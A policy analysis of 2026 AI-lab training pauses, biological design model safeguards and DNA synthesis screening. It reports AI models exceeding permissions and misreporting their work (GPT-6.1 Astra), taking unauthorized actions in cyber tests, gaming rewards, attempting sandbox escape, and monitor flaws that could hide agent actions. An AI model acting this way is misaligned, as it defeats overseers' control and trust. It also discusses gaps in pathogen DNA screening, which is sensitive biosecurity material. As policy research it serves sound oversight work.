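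The pause was long enough to uncover serious problems, but OpenAI alone decided when it had fixed them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, during a pilot review. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but as of late October they had not verified this.

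### GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days before training resumed, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October and had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model's greater independence was part of the problem. OpenAI had designed it to persist when it met an obstacle, and in one test it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely than earlier models to mislead users about what it had done. The article also reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, judged the model below the required standard for staying within its permissions.

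OpenAI made a real commercial sacrifice by giving up a flagship product while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But it could reuse the underlying model for further training, and it soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. The launch came on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). That was between two and a half and seven weeks later than the October plan.

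GPT-6.2 Astra is also more powerful. It was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Shelving one version kept a model with known faults from the public but did not slow OpenAI's overall progress much.

OpenAI had promised in August to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. Cancelling GPT-6.1 fits that promise, although the August text set no threshold that required it. OpenAI also had a good business reason to cancel, because an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its work is a bad product, and OpenAI could be sued if the agent damaged a customer's systems.

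### Anthropic's changes before and after its own incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cyber tests. An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told it had no internet access. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the testers had deliberately provided internet access.

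Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which it runs models. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause.

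Neither of the two promises to delay that remain in Anthropic's safety framework seems to have required the pause. The pause had little visible commercial effect. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after announcing it and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, though both models may have finished the affected training before the pause.

The company's decisions in the spring probably cost more. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Staff could return to their old work only after their team met strict criteria, which most teams had done by early summer.

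Anthropic did this before it disclosed any incident, so public embarrassment can't explain it. Gizmodo notes that the staff changes began around the time Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly. But Anthropic also had its own assets to protect. It believed Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

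Anthropic later tested whether flawed training environments could lead to dangerous behaviour by training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In cyber simulations, this model tried to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems to get a better score. None of the publicly available models Anthropic put through the same simulations behaved as badly. The experiment doesn't prove what caused the July incidents, but it suggests that the month spent repairing environments was worthwhile.

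The repairs were not enough, however, and Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. A company can keep a promise to pause when tests find a danger and still release a model with dangers the tests missed.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

In its August post, Anthropic distinguished between one company choosing safety over speed and a whole industry slowing down together. It wanted, as soon as possible, a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the industry to do so. Some of its leaders and many of its employees had recently signed a letter calling for more coordination. "Lawful" presumably refers to competition law, which can prohibit rivals from privately agreeing to withhold products.

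Dario Amodei made the same case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for coordination among companies and among countries, but the only step Anthropic took on its own was to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company won't slow the frontier alone. He also reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use its models to build better ones.

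The game shows why a developer might sincerely ask for coordination. A verifiable agreement would make each company more confident that the other will hold back, and a penalty for breaking it could make restraint worthwhile whatever the other does. But a developer that doesn't want to slow down can also call for coordination, because it gives up nothing until the others agree.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists Meta among the developers that had disclosed models accessing real organisations during tests, so an incident may have contributed to the delay. The delay is weak evidence for his view as long as its length and cost are unclear.

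### How far the restraint goes

There is a good case that OpenAI and Anthropic showed real restraint. OpenAI held back its largest planned run and later shelved a flagship model, with no guarantee that Anthropic would do something similar. Anthropic stopped most work on new features in April, the same month OpenAI introduced two specialised cyber models. If they had strictly followed the game's logic, they would have held back only if they expected their rivals to do the same or thought that going ahead would hurt them whatever their rivals did.

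For most of the 2026 pauses, the second explanation is at least as likely. When a developer's own agents break into someone else's computers, the developer faces lawsuits and a loss of trust even if its competitors are more reckless. It therefore has a reason to stop even when a competitor clause would let it continue. Misuse is different because much of the harm falls on outsiders, and the developer can argue that a rival's model would have helped the attacker just as much.

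The pauses are therefore weaker evidence about dual-use commitments than they first appear. Only the Astra delay was largely about misuse, and OpenAI was also worried about what that model might do on its own. Anthropic's nine weeks of restricted access to Mythos-class models are more relevant, because the company gave up public sales to keep a dangerous skill from attackers.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, though it held back a few runs for longer, and most of Anthropic's lasted several weeks. None gave a rival much time to build a lasting lead. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when it paused some training, but thezvi attributes this mainly to unpopular Claude models and the appeal of Astra.

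Investors don't seem to have been put off. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on 19 November, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These figures suggest both companies could have afforded longer pauses, although part of their value depends on investors expecting them to keep releasing better models. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

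The evidence suggests that companies will give up weeks of progress at their own expense, especially when a problem threatens them directly. For longer delays, Anthropic's policy and prospectus both support the less favourable reading, that it will hold back only if others do too. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet faced a decision about a delay that long.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised, with no such condition, that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He also said it would not give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident enough, so outsiders would struggle to prove a breach. The promise is also in tension with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which still lets it proceed in many cases because its rivals are doing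 so.

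## Biological design models and their developers' commitments

Developers of biological design models more often weigh caution against open science, because universities build most of these models and their researchers expect to share their work. Language-model developers mostly weigh it against revenue and the risk of falling behind. Biological design models are also more specialised. A researcher might specify part of a protein and get back a complete design, which a laboratory must then make and test. A model that helps design a protein to block a disease could, in principle, also help someone design a harmful one.

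EvolutionaryScale is a useful case because it made explicit promises when it launched in 2024, and the same team released new models under a different owner two years later.

### EvolutionaryScale and ESM3

Former Meta researchers founded EvolutionaryScale to continue their work on ESM, a family of models trained on proteins. The company introduced itself in June 2024 as a public benefit company with a Responsible Development Framework. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, it promised to:

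- communicate the benefits and risks of its research
- "proactively and rigorously evaluate" the risks of its models before public deployment
- adopt precautionary guardrails and other ways of reducing risk
- keep people in government, policy and civil society informed.

Outsiders can check whether an evaluation came before a release, but the other three promises would be hard to break. The list also doesn't include any test result that would stop a release, so it is much weaker than an if-then commitment.

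EvolutionaryScale's first model, ESM3, learned from billions of natural proteins by predicting parts that the developers had hidden. To demonstrate the model, the team used it to design a new version of the fluorescent protein that makes some jellyfish glow. They tested two batches of 96 designs and found one about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although its sequence was only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. EvolutionaryScale estimated that natural evolution would take more than 500 million years to produce a difference that large.

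*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3 models with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale published the weights of only a 1.4-billion-parameter version and kept the largest model behind an API. On one set of difficult design tasks, a fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model solved 14.2%, compared with 44.6% for the 98-billion-parameter one.

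EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company also trained the open model on less data, removing virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. These precautions were sensible because the company could not recall the model after releasing it.

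*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on virus-related tests. Before publishing the weights, EvolutionaryScale also gave outside scientists access to the open model and a report on its risk evaluations. According to the ESM3 paper, these reviewers all thought the benefits of release greatly outweighed the risks. EvolutionaryScale organised the review itself, so the verdict is weaker evidence than one from an independently chosen panel. Still, the company did what its framework promised, and its promises to evaluate risk and adopt guardrails rate as "kept" for ESM3.

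Some of the restrictions clearly served the developer's commercial interests. The open model's licence banned commercial use, including drug development, and banned people from using the model to train similar ones. Those terms protect revenue but would do little to deter someone planning a biological attack. The API served both safety and commercial interests, as OpenAI's API for GPT-3 did.

### The same team at Biohub

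Biohub reports that EvolutionaryScale joined it in 2025. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) describes Biohub as an institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Alex Rives, EvolutionaryScale's former chief scientist, is now Biohub's head of science, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*.

On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced the open release of ESMC, which learns patterns in protein sequences, and ESMFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. Biohub had used ESMFold2 to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the antibody-based designs. Biohub said the computer search took days instead of months or years.

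The announcement did not mention safety. Biohub covered it in the model cards and in the documentation published with the code, *A world model of protein biology*. The table compares these accounts with the earlier open release.

| | ESM3's open model, 2024 | ESMC and ESMFold2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation before release | Yes | Yes, by Biohub's account, with details in an appendix to its preprint |
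| Data left out of training | Viral data and some proteins from other dangerous organisms | The documentation and model cards mention no exclusion |
| Outside review | Scientists reviewed the model and the risk evaluations | The documentation mentions contact with experts but names no outside reviewer |
| Licence | Non-commercial use only | MIT licence, which allows commercial use |

Biohub had set up a safety team, which assessed every part of the release. The team tested for uplift on specific tasks relevant to misuse and considered which comparable open models already existed. Comparing with existing models is reasonable, because a new model adds little risk if an attacker can already download one that is just as good. But it also means that each release makes the next one easier to justify, as with a competitor clause.

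Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf*, the model card for the largest version of ESMC, lists three sources of protein sequences and does not mention removing any. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, outside researchers Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) studied several ESM models and found that ESM3's open version was the only one trained without viral sequences. The team therefore did not apply its most prominent safeguard from 2024, excluding viral sequences from the training data, to ESMC.

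The same study found, somewhat reassuringly, that ESMC was still poor at modelling most human viruses, even though its training data included them. The researchers hid parts of proteins and measured how well ESMC could fill them in. Smaller models already met the study's standard on proteins from animals, plants, bacteria and other cellular life. The largest ESMC model met it on only about 17% of proteins from human viruses, up from about 5% for the smallest. The study did not test whether the model could help anyone do harm, so it can't replace Biohub's own evaluation. The improvement with size also suggests that later models may do better on human viruses.

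Filters on Biohub's free online platform block keywords and sequences associated with controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for access, and a decision may take up to 30 days (*Request for Research Access*). The filters don't apply to copies of the models that people run on their own computers. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans weapons research and attempts to bypass safety controls.

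The policy also bans testing the safeguards for any purpose "that could enable misuse or harm". An honest outside evaluator might worry about breaking this rule, because a report on a weak filter could also help an attacker. Biohub could solve this by inviting named evaluators to test the platform and publishing what they find.

Biohub may have had specialist advice. The preprint lists Jassi Pannu as a co-author, and a biosecurity researcher of the same name at Johns Hopkins University co-wrote the paper by Bloomfield and colleagues. If they are the same person, that is a good sign about the evaluation, although a co-author is not an outside reviewer.

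Biohub's release documents do not mention the framework, so it is unclear whether EvolutionaryScale's promises still applied in 2026. If they did apply, the promise to evaluate models before deployment rates as "kept", based on Biohub's account. The framework never included a promise to exclude viral data or seek outside review, so Biohub could drop both without breaking it. A promise of "precautionary guardrails" lets the developer choose which guardrails to use for each release.

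The move to a nonprofit also suggests that business reasons explained part of the team's earlier caution. The December 2024 model card for a medium-sized ESMC model, *esmc-600m-2024-12*, limited it to non-commercial use. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Biohub vice president Sal Candido said the team had built ESMC about a year and a half before the open release. Once the team no longer had to earn money from its models, it published the largest ESMC under a licence that allows commercial use. But Biohub may have concluded from its evaluations that ESMC posed little risk, and its release did not include the 98-billion-parameter ESM3.

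### Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3

Evo 2 is better evidence of a safety motive. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained this 40-billion-parameter model on DNA from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It then published the weights. Arc had no obvious commercial reason to make its model worse on these viruses, so the exclusion is hard to explain except as a precaution.

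Leaving data out of Evo 2's training had the intended effect at release. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model performed poorly when researchers used it to predict how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Arc also assessed the model's risks and ran safety-related tests before release, which few developers of biological models do. However, leaving data out may not remove a capability permanently. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also raises this limit.

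Excluding data also hinders defenders. EvolutionaryScale's launch post cites work by the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep, which used an earlier ESM model to identify dangerous variants of the COVID-19 virus and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A model trained on little data about human viruses would be less useful in the next pandemic, so the right amount of data to exclude depends on who will have access to the model.

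Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. At its launch in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. The website also limited predictions to a fixed set of small molecules, as *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* notes.

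DeepMind had consulted more than 50 outside experts, including biosecurity specialists. But its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, and DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told *Nature* at the time that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's commercial work. The limit on small molecules is consistent with both biosecurity and commercial motives, because it kept rivals from testing new drug candidates and would also have hindered someone looking for new poisons.

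Many scientists objected that they could not properly check the published results without the code. DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so in November 2024. Academics still had to apply for the weights, and companies could not use them. Excluding companies does more to protect a drug business than to prevent an attack, since a dangerous person could work at a university. Commercial motives therefore probably explain much of the remaining restriction, though the reason for withholding the model during the first six months is less clear.

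The restriction on AlphaFold 3 may matter less now. Biohub's *ESMFold2* reports that its open model matches or beats AlphaFold 3 on several standard tests, including predictions of how proteins bind to each other. If so, a company that can't use AlphaFold 3 has a free alternative, and so does anyone DeepMind would have turned away for safety reasons.

### The protein design commitments

In March 2024, a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments for the responsible use of AI in their field. More than 160 people had signed by the time ESM3 launched. Signatories promised to do research that benefits society and to avoid work likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. They agreed to support work to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

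The rule on buying DNA is the most useful of the commitments because it specifies an action. A university could check compliance in an afternoon by comparing a laboratory's invoices with a list of suppliers that screen orders. The other commitments depend heavily on judgement. For example, a scientist who studies how viruses escape immunity can sincerely believe that the work benefits society, while a colleague thinks it is too dangerous to publish.

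Nobody is responsible for checking whether signatories keep these commitments, and those who ignore them face no penalty. The group's compliance therefore rates as "cannot be verified". Individual scientists' signatures also don't bind their employers, which often decide how to release a model. The commitments may still influence behaviour, because protein design is a fairly small field in which a scientist's reputation with colleagues matters. The ESM3 team, for example, cited the community's principles as guidance for its open release. But people who sign such a statement are probably already more careful than average, so their good conduct would be weak evidence of its effect.

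### How many biological models have safeguards

The best overall figures come from a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. It covers 1,196 biology-relevant models released since September 2024, including general language models and specialised tools. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the survey.

Epoch searched academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. It used language models to discard papers that did not introduce a relevant biological model and to extract details from the rest. Researchers then reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand, selected on criteria such as citations, publication in a leading journal or a prominent developer. They also checked every biological model for which the language models had found a safeguard.

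The survey distinguishes three practices. A risk assessment is a formal process before release, such as analyzing possible misuse or consulting biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous. A safeguard is a measure to reduce harm, such as filtering outputs, limiting access or removing dangerous sequences from the training data.

| Share of models with | All 1,196 models |
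|---|---|
| A documented risk assessment | 2.5% |
| A reported risk-related evaluation | 2.3% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |

The average for safeguards hides a large difference between frontier language models and the other biological models. Of the language models, 95% (about 21 of 22) had at least one safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the others (about 17 of roughly 1,170). Among those 17, about 11 used safety techniques after the main training and six used filtered training data. Only one filtered requests or answers during use, which was the main safeguard in the language models.

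Epoch's method could miss some safeguards. Researchers checked the positive results by hand but checked negative ones only in the notable group. A developer might have taken precautions without describing them in a paper. Epoch also left out papers it would have had to buy individually, and it had little information about models that drug companies keep to themselves. The true share of models with safeguards is therefore probably somewhat higher than 1.4%, but these gaps are unlikely to account for most of the difference from language models.

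The survey also doesn't measure whether the safeguards work. A developer that removed a few sequences and one that vetted every user would both count as having a safeguard. Epoch withholds details of individual models' safeguards from its public database but will share them with researchers who have a legitimate interest. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents the public from seeing which developers account for the low figure.

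Villalobos and Atanasov, also at Epoch, got a similar result in an earlier survey in 2025. Fewer than 3% of the more than 360 biological models they examined had any safeguards, though the most capable ones, including ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. The two surveys covered different sets of models, so comparing them doesn't show whether practice improved.

### Whether most of these models need safeguards

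Many researchers would say that 1.4% is not alarming, because most biological models pose little risk and sharing them does a lot of good. They are largely right about the risk. Nearly half of the models in Epoch's database design proteins or small molecules, often for ordinary medical or industrial purposes. A program that predicts whether a drug candidate will attach to one human protein probably needs no biosecurity review. A model that predicts how easily a virus will spread needs much more care, but Epoch's overall percentage counts both equally.

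People who want stricter controls accept that these needn't cover every biological tool or dataset. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote that biological tools don't all present the same risk and concentrated on those that help people design or modify something. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data fully open. The disagreement is therefore mostly about a small group of models, and a target of 100% for the whole field would waste a lot of scientists' time.

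There is also good evidence that openness has benefits. Epoch found 253 models that other researchers had built by adapting an existing one, and 58 of them used ESM-2, an open model from the team that later built ESM3. Most of this work would have been slower or more expensive if every group had to train its own model or negotiate access. Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that develops protein design software, told the US government that better and more accessible tools could help cure diseases and tackle pollution. It also acknowledged that people could deliberately or accidentally use them in ways that threaten public health.

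The reply is weaker as a defence of skipping risk assessments. A developer can't know that a model is harmless without considering how someone might misuse it. Epoch found that only 3% of models came with either a risk assessment or a risk-related evaluation. If most of the others are as safe as their developers believe, documenting why would take little work, perhaps an hour and a paragraph in the paper for a simple tool.

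General-purpose AI could also make specialised tools riskier than they look in isolation. Many biological models are hard to use, which has kept some unqualified people away from them. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that AI agents could choose the right tool, run it and explain the results. It also cited recent experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into individual tools. A university laboratory that judged its model safe in 2024 because only experts could operate it may need to reassess that judgement.

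### Proposals for tiered access

Several proposals try to protect the benefits of openness by restricting only what is most dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats, proposes one such approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The framework describes four risk levels, and access to each tool would depend on its level. Anyone could use the safest tools without a check, while users of the riskiest would have to document their project and have an institution oversee it.

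*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes safeguards modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would compare a model's outputs with known dangerous sequences, and the developer would watch for behaviour that did not fit a user's stated research. The proposal needs no new law, so developers could start immediately. It would be less fair to capable scientists outside established institutions, and universities might hesitate to accept responsibility for what their staff do with a model.

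Both approaches work best when the developer hosts the model, but only 3.8% of the models in Epoch's survey are available solely through an API. Hosting costs money every month, which is a serious obstacle for a university group whose grant ends in two years.

Bloomfield and colleagues would control the data instead. More than 100 researchers had endorsed some form of data control at a meeting to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. The paper proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for information about pathogens:

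| Level | What it covers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 to 3 | Data on viruses, with the level rising as the data reveals more about the danger to animals and people | Increasingly strict controls |
| 4 | Data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous | The strictest controls |

Approved scientists could analyze the most sensitive data inside secure computer systems but could not take the data away. Health researchers in England already study patient records in a similar way. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

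The plan focuses on new data because governments can't easily withdraw data that scientists have already published. This makes it less useful against current models but avoids disrupting most existing research. The plan also assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain a given ability. The results for ESM3 and Evo 2 support this, but the authors acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses will spread or survive from genetic sequences alone. If future models can learn dangerous abilities from data that seems harmless, the levels would need revising.

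A data rule would be easier to check than the promises that EvolutionaryScale and the protein designers made. A few large databases supply much of the field, so regulators could check whether those databases control access instead of inspecting more than a thousand models. But neither data controls nor user checks would catch everyone, and the Frontier Model Forum also recommends later safeguards, such as screening DNA orders before a company turns a digital design into physical material.

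## Voluntary screening by DNA synthesis companies

Biologists voluntarily limited dangerous work long before anyone could order a gene online. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

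In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, had set up an advisory committee the previous October, and it first met right after the conference. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia traces the NIH's 1976 guidelines to Asilomar. Institutions had to follow those guidelines to receive NIH money for this research.

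Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, so it is hard to prove that everyone complied, but most scientists had good reasons to. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them knew one another. The pause lasted only about seven months, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. Once the guidelines were in force, a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants.

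A company that makes DNA to order has much more to lose by being careful, because it competes on price and delivery time and a rival can take any order it refuses. It may also never meet its customers. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and American policy on DNA orders still has a similar gap.

### How a company checks an order

In 2002, researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that someone could build a dangerous virus without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private organisations then developed screening software for synthesis companies to use voluntarily.

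Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* describes screening at Blue Heron, an early American supplier. Software compared each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and flagged close matches. A company expert then assessed the risk of the flagged sequence, checked who the customer was and verified that the intended use was legitimate. The expert is necessary because matches are often harmless. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, and vaccine developers have good reasons to order parts of a virus.

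Expert review is also the expensive part of screening. Suppose a company receives 1,000 orders, its software flags 20 of them, and an expert who costs $100 an hour spends an hour on each. The reviews cost $2,000, or $2 per order received. That is 1% of revenue if the average order sells for $200, but 10% if the price falls to $20. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* predicts that screening will take a growing share of costs for this reason. A flagged order must also wait for the expert, and perhaps for the customer's answers, while a competitor that skips review can start work immediately.

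The industry's first joint effort struggled because it lacked money. In October 2007, a group of companies and the FBI set up a channel for reporting suspicious orders. The group relied on volunteers, and Issues in Science and Technology reports that it gradually became inactive.

### Two standards in 2009

By 2009, companies disagreed about how much screening to leave to software. The International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which five German companies had founded two years earlier, wanted an expert to assess every flagged sequence. If the expert confirmed a risk, the company would fill the order only for a legitimate customer who could show the research was benevolent, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*.

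Two other suppliers, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed a cheaper scheme in which software would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, leaving much less for experts to do. The software would miss any dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list. At the time, the US government's list of the most strictly controlled pathogens and toxins left out many pathogens that infect people, including the SARS coronavirus.

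Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar at Berkeley who helped write the IASB code, compared the contest to a commercial standards war. In Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, he said that if enough companies joined, "the war will be over". Press coverage of the dispute was awkward for the cheaper scheme's backers, because the industry's customers included large drug companies with reputations to protect. The scheme did not last the year. Competition between the standards and the press coverage probably both contributed, but it is hard to tell how much, and Maurer took part in the contest and is also its main historian.

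In November 2009, DNA2.0 and GENEART joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose common protocol kept expert review of flagged orders. Its members agreed to:

- screen the sequences of gene orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens and against international reference collections
- check the customers who place the orders
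- refuse and report orders where necessary
- keep records and comply with regulations.

A shared standard made it harder for the largest suppliers to undercut one another by dropping the expert, but it did little to show whether they followed the rules. Applicants must demonstrate that they can screen, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium does not require them to take another test after joining. A member could therefore let its software go out of date or cut its expert staff without failing any check. On the five-way scale, the members' promise to follow the protocol rates as "cannot be verified".

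The consortium's share of the world's gene synthesis capacity is also uncertain. The five founders claimed about 80% in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Years later, with more members, the consortium still claimed about 80%, according to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*. Both figures are the industry's own estimates, and because they measure capacity rather than the number of companies, the remaining 20% could include many small suppliers.

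### What large buyers can enforce

In *The New Self-Governance*, Maurer (2017) compares artificial DNA with five other industries that wrote and enforced their own rules, including tuna, lumber and coffee. He argues that a private standard doesn't need every company's consent if enough large buyers insist on it, because suppliers that depend on repeat orders have to comply or lose the business.

His simplest example is tuna. In response to reports that fishermen were killing dolphins, the largest processor, StarKist, announced it would buy only fish caught under a dolphin-safe standard. Two competitors copied it almost immediately, and together the three made 84% of US canned tuna sales. Suppliers found it cheaper to apply the higher standard to everything than to keep separate facilities for less demanding customers. By 2007, fishing was killing about 3,000 dolphins a year, down from 80,000.

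DNA suppliers have a similar reason to screen everyone, because once a company has paid for software and experts, it saves little by exempting some customers. A large buyer's threat to leave can also serve as the penalty that makes restraint profitable in the two-developer game. California's public universities have used this kind of influence. *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists the University of California's 2023 guidance on buying gene synthesis products, a sample attestation form, and a supplier list that the university maintains with California State University.

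But the comparison with tuna also shows two weaknesses in DNA screening. The tuna companies paid an environmental group to inspect canneries, docks and fishing vessels regularly, whereas the IGSC tested its members only when they joined. Incomplete coverage is also much more dangerous with DNA. If a tenth of tuna boats ignore the rules, the rest still save most of the dolphins. But someone trying to build a virus needs only one careless supplier, and the industry will never fear losing that person's business.

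### A covert test of 38 companies

For years, outsiders had little evidence of how well screening worked. In October 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who led the team, told a US Senate committee in July 2024 that 36 of them shipped the fragments (Esvelt, 2024). The 1918 virus killed more than 50 million people, and federal researchers had published its genome in 2005, so the companies only had to recognize a known danger.

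Together, the fragments were enough to generate the virus. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the team also obtained all the genetic material needed to make the toxin ricin. The researchers concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use that month had failed.

The result doesn't prove that 36 companies broke a promise or would have supplied a terrorist. Each company could see only its own order and couldn't know that others were supplying the rest. A single fragment of a flu virus cannot cause an infection and may be useful in ordinary research. The recipient would still have needed considerable skill to turn the fragments into a virus, and it is unclear how closely a test by experienced biologists matches what a criminal could manage.

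This defence works better for the individual companies than for the system they had built. Screening is meant to stop a customer from assembling a dangerous virus, and a customer can order from more than one company. The industry had shared a protocol for 14 years and could have developed a confidential way to compare suspicious orders, though companies might have worried about revealing their customers' research plans. Esvelt stressed in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that check orders for hazardous sequences had supplied fragments.

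The suppliers did not know they were taking part, so the test produced evidence that company statements and an entry exam could not. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research network, later planned a different kind of test. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes how it would test suppliers in 2024 and 2025 using customers and sequences that posed different levels of risk. The organisers consulted suppliers, law enforcement agencies and biosecurity experts about what to test. Suppliers are more likely to accept and use the results of a test they helped design, but they can also steer it away from their weak points.

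If testers published each company's results, an attacker could use them to find the most careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, which funded the stress tests, wants disclosures to leave enough uncertainty to prevent this. Its strategy for 2030 also includes a target for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Testers could publish the overall pass rate and give a regulator the names of companies that fail. Large buyers would also need those names to move their business elsewhere.

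### Repairing the software before publishing the flaw

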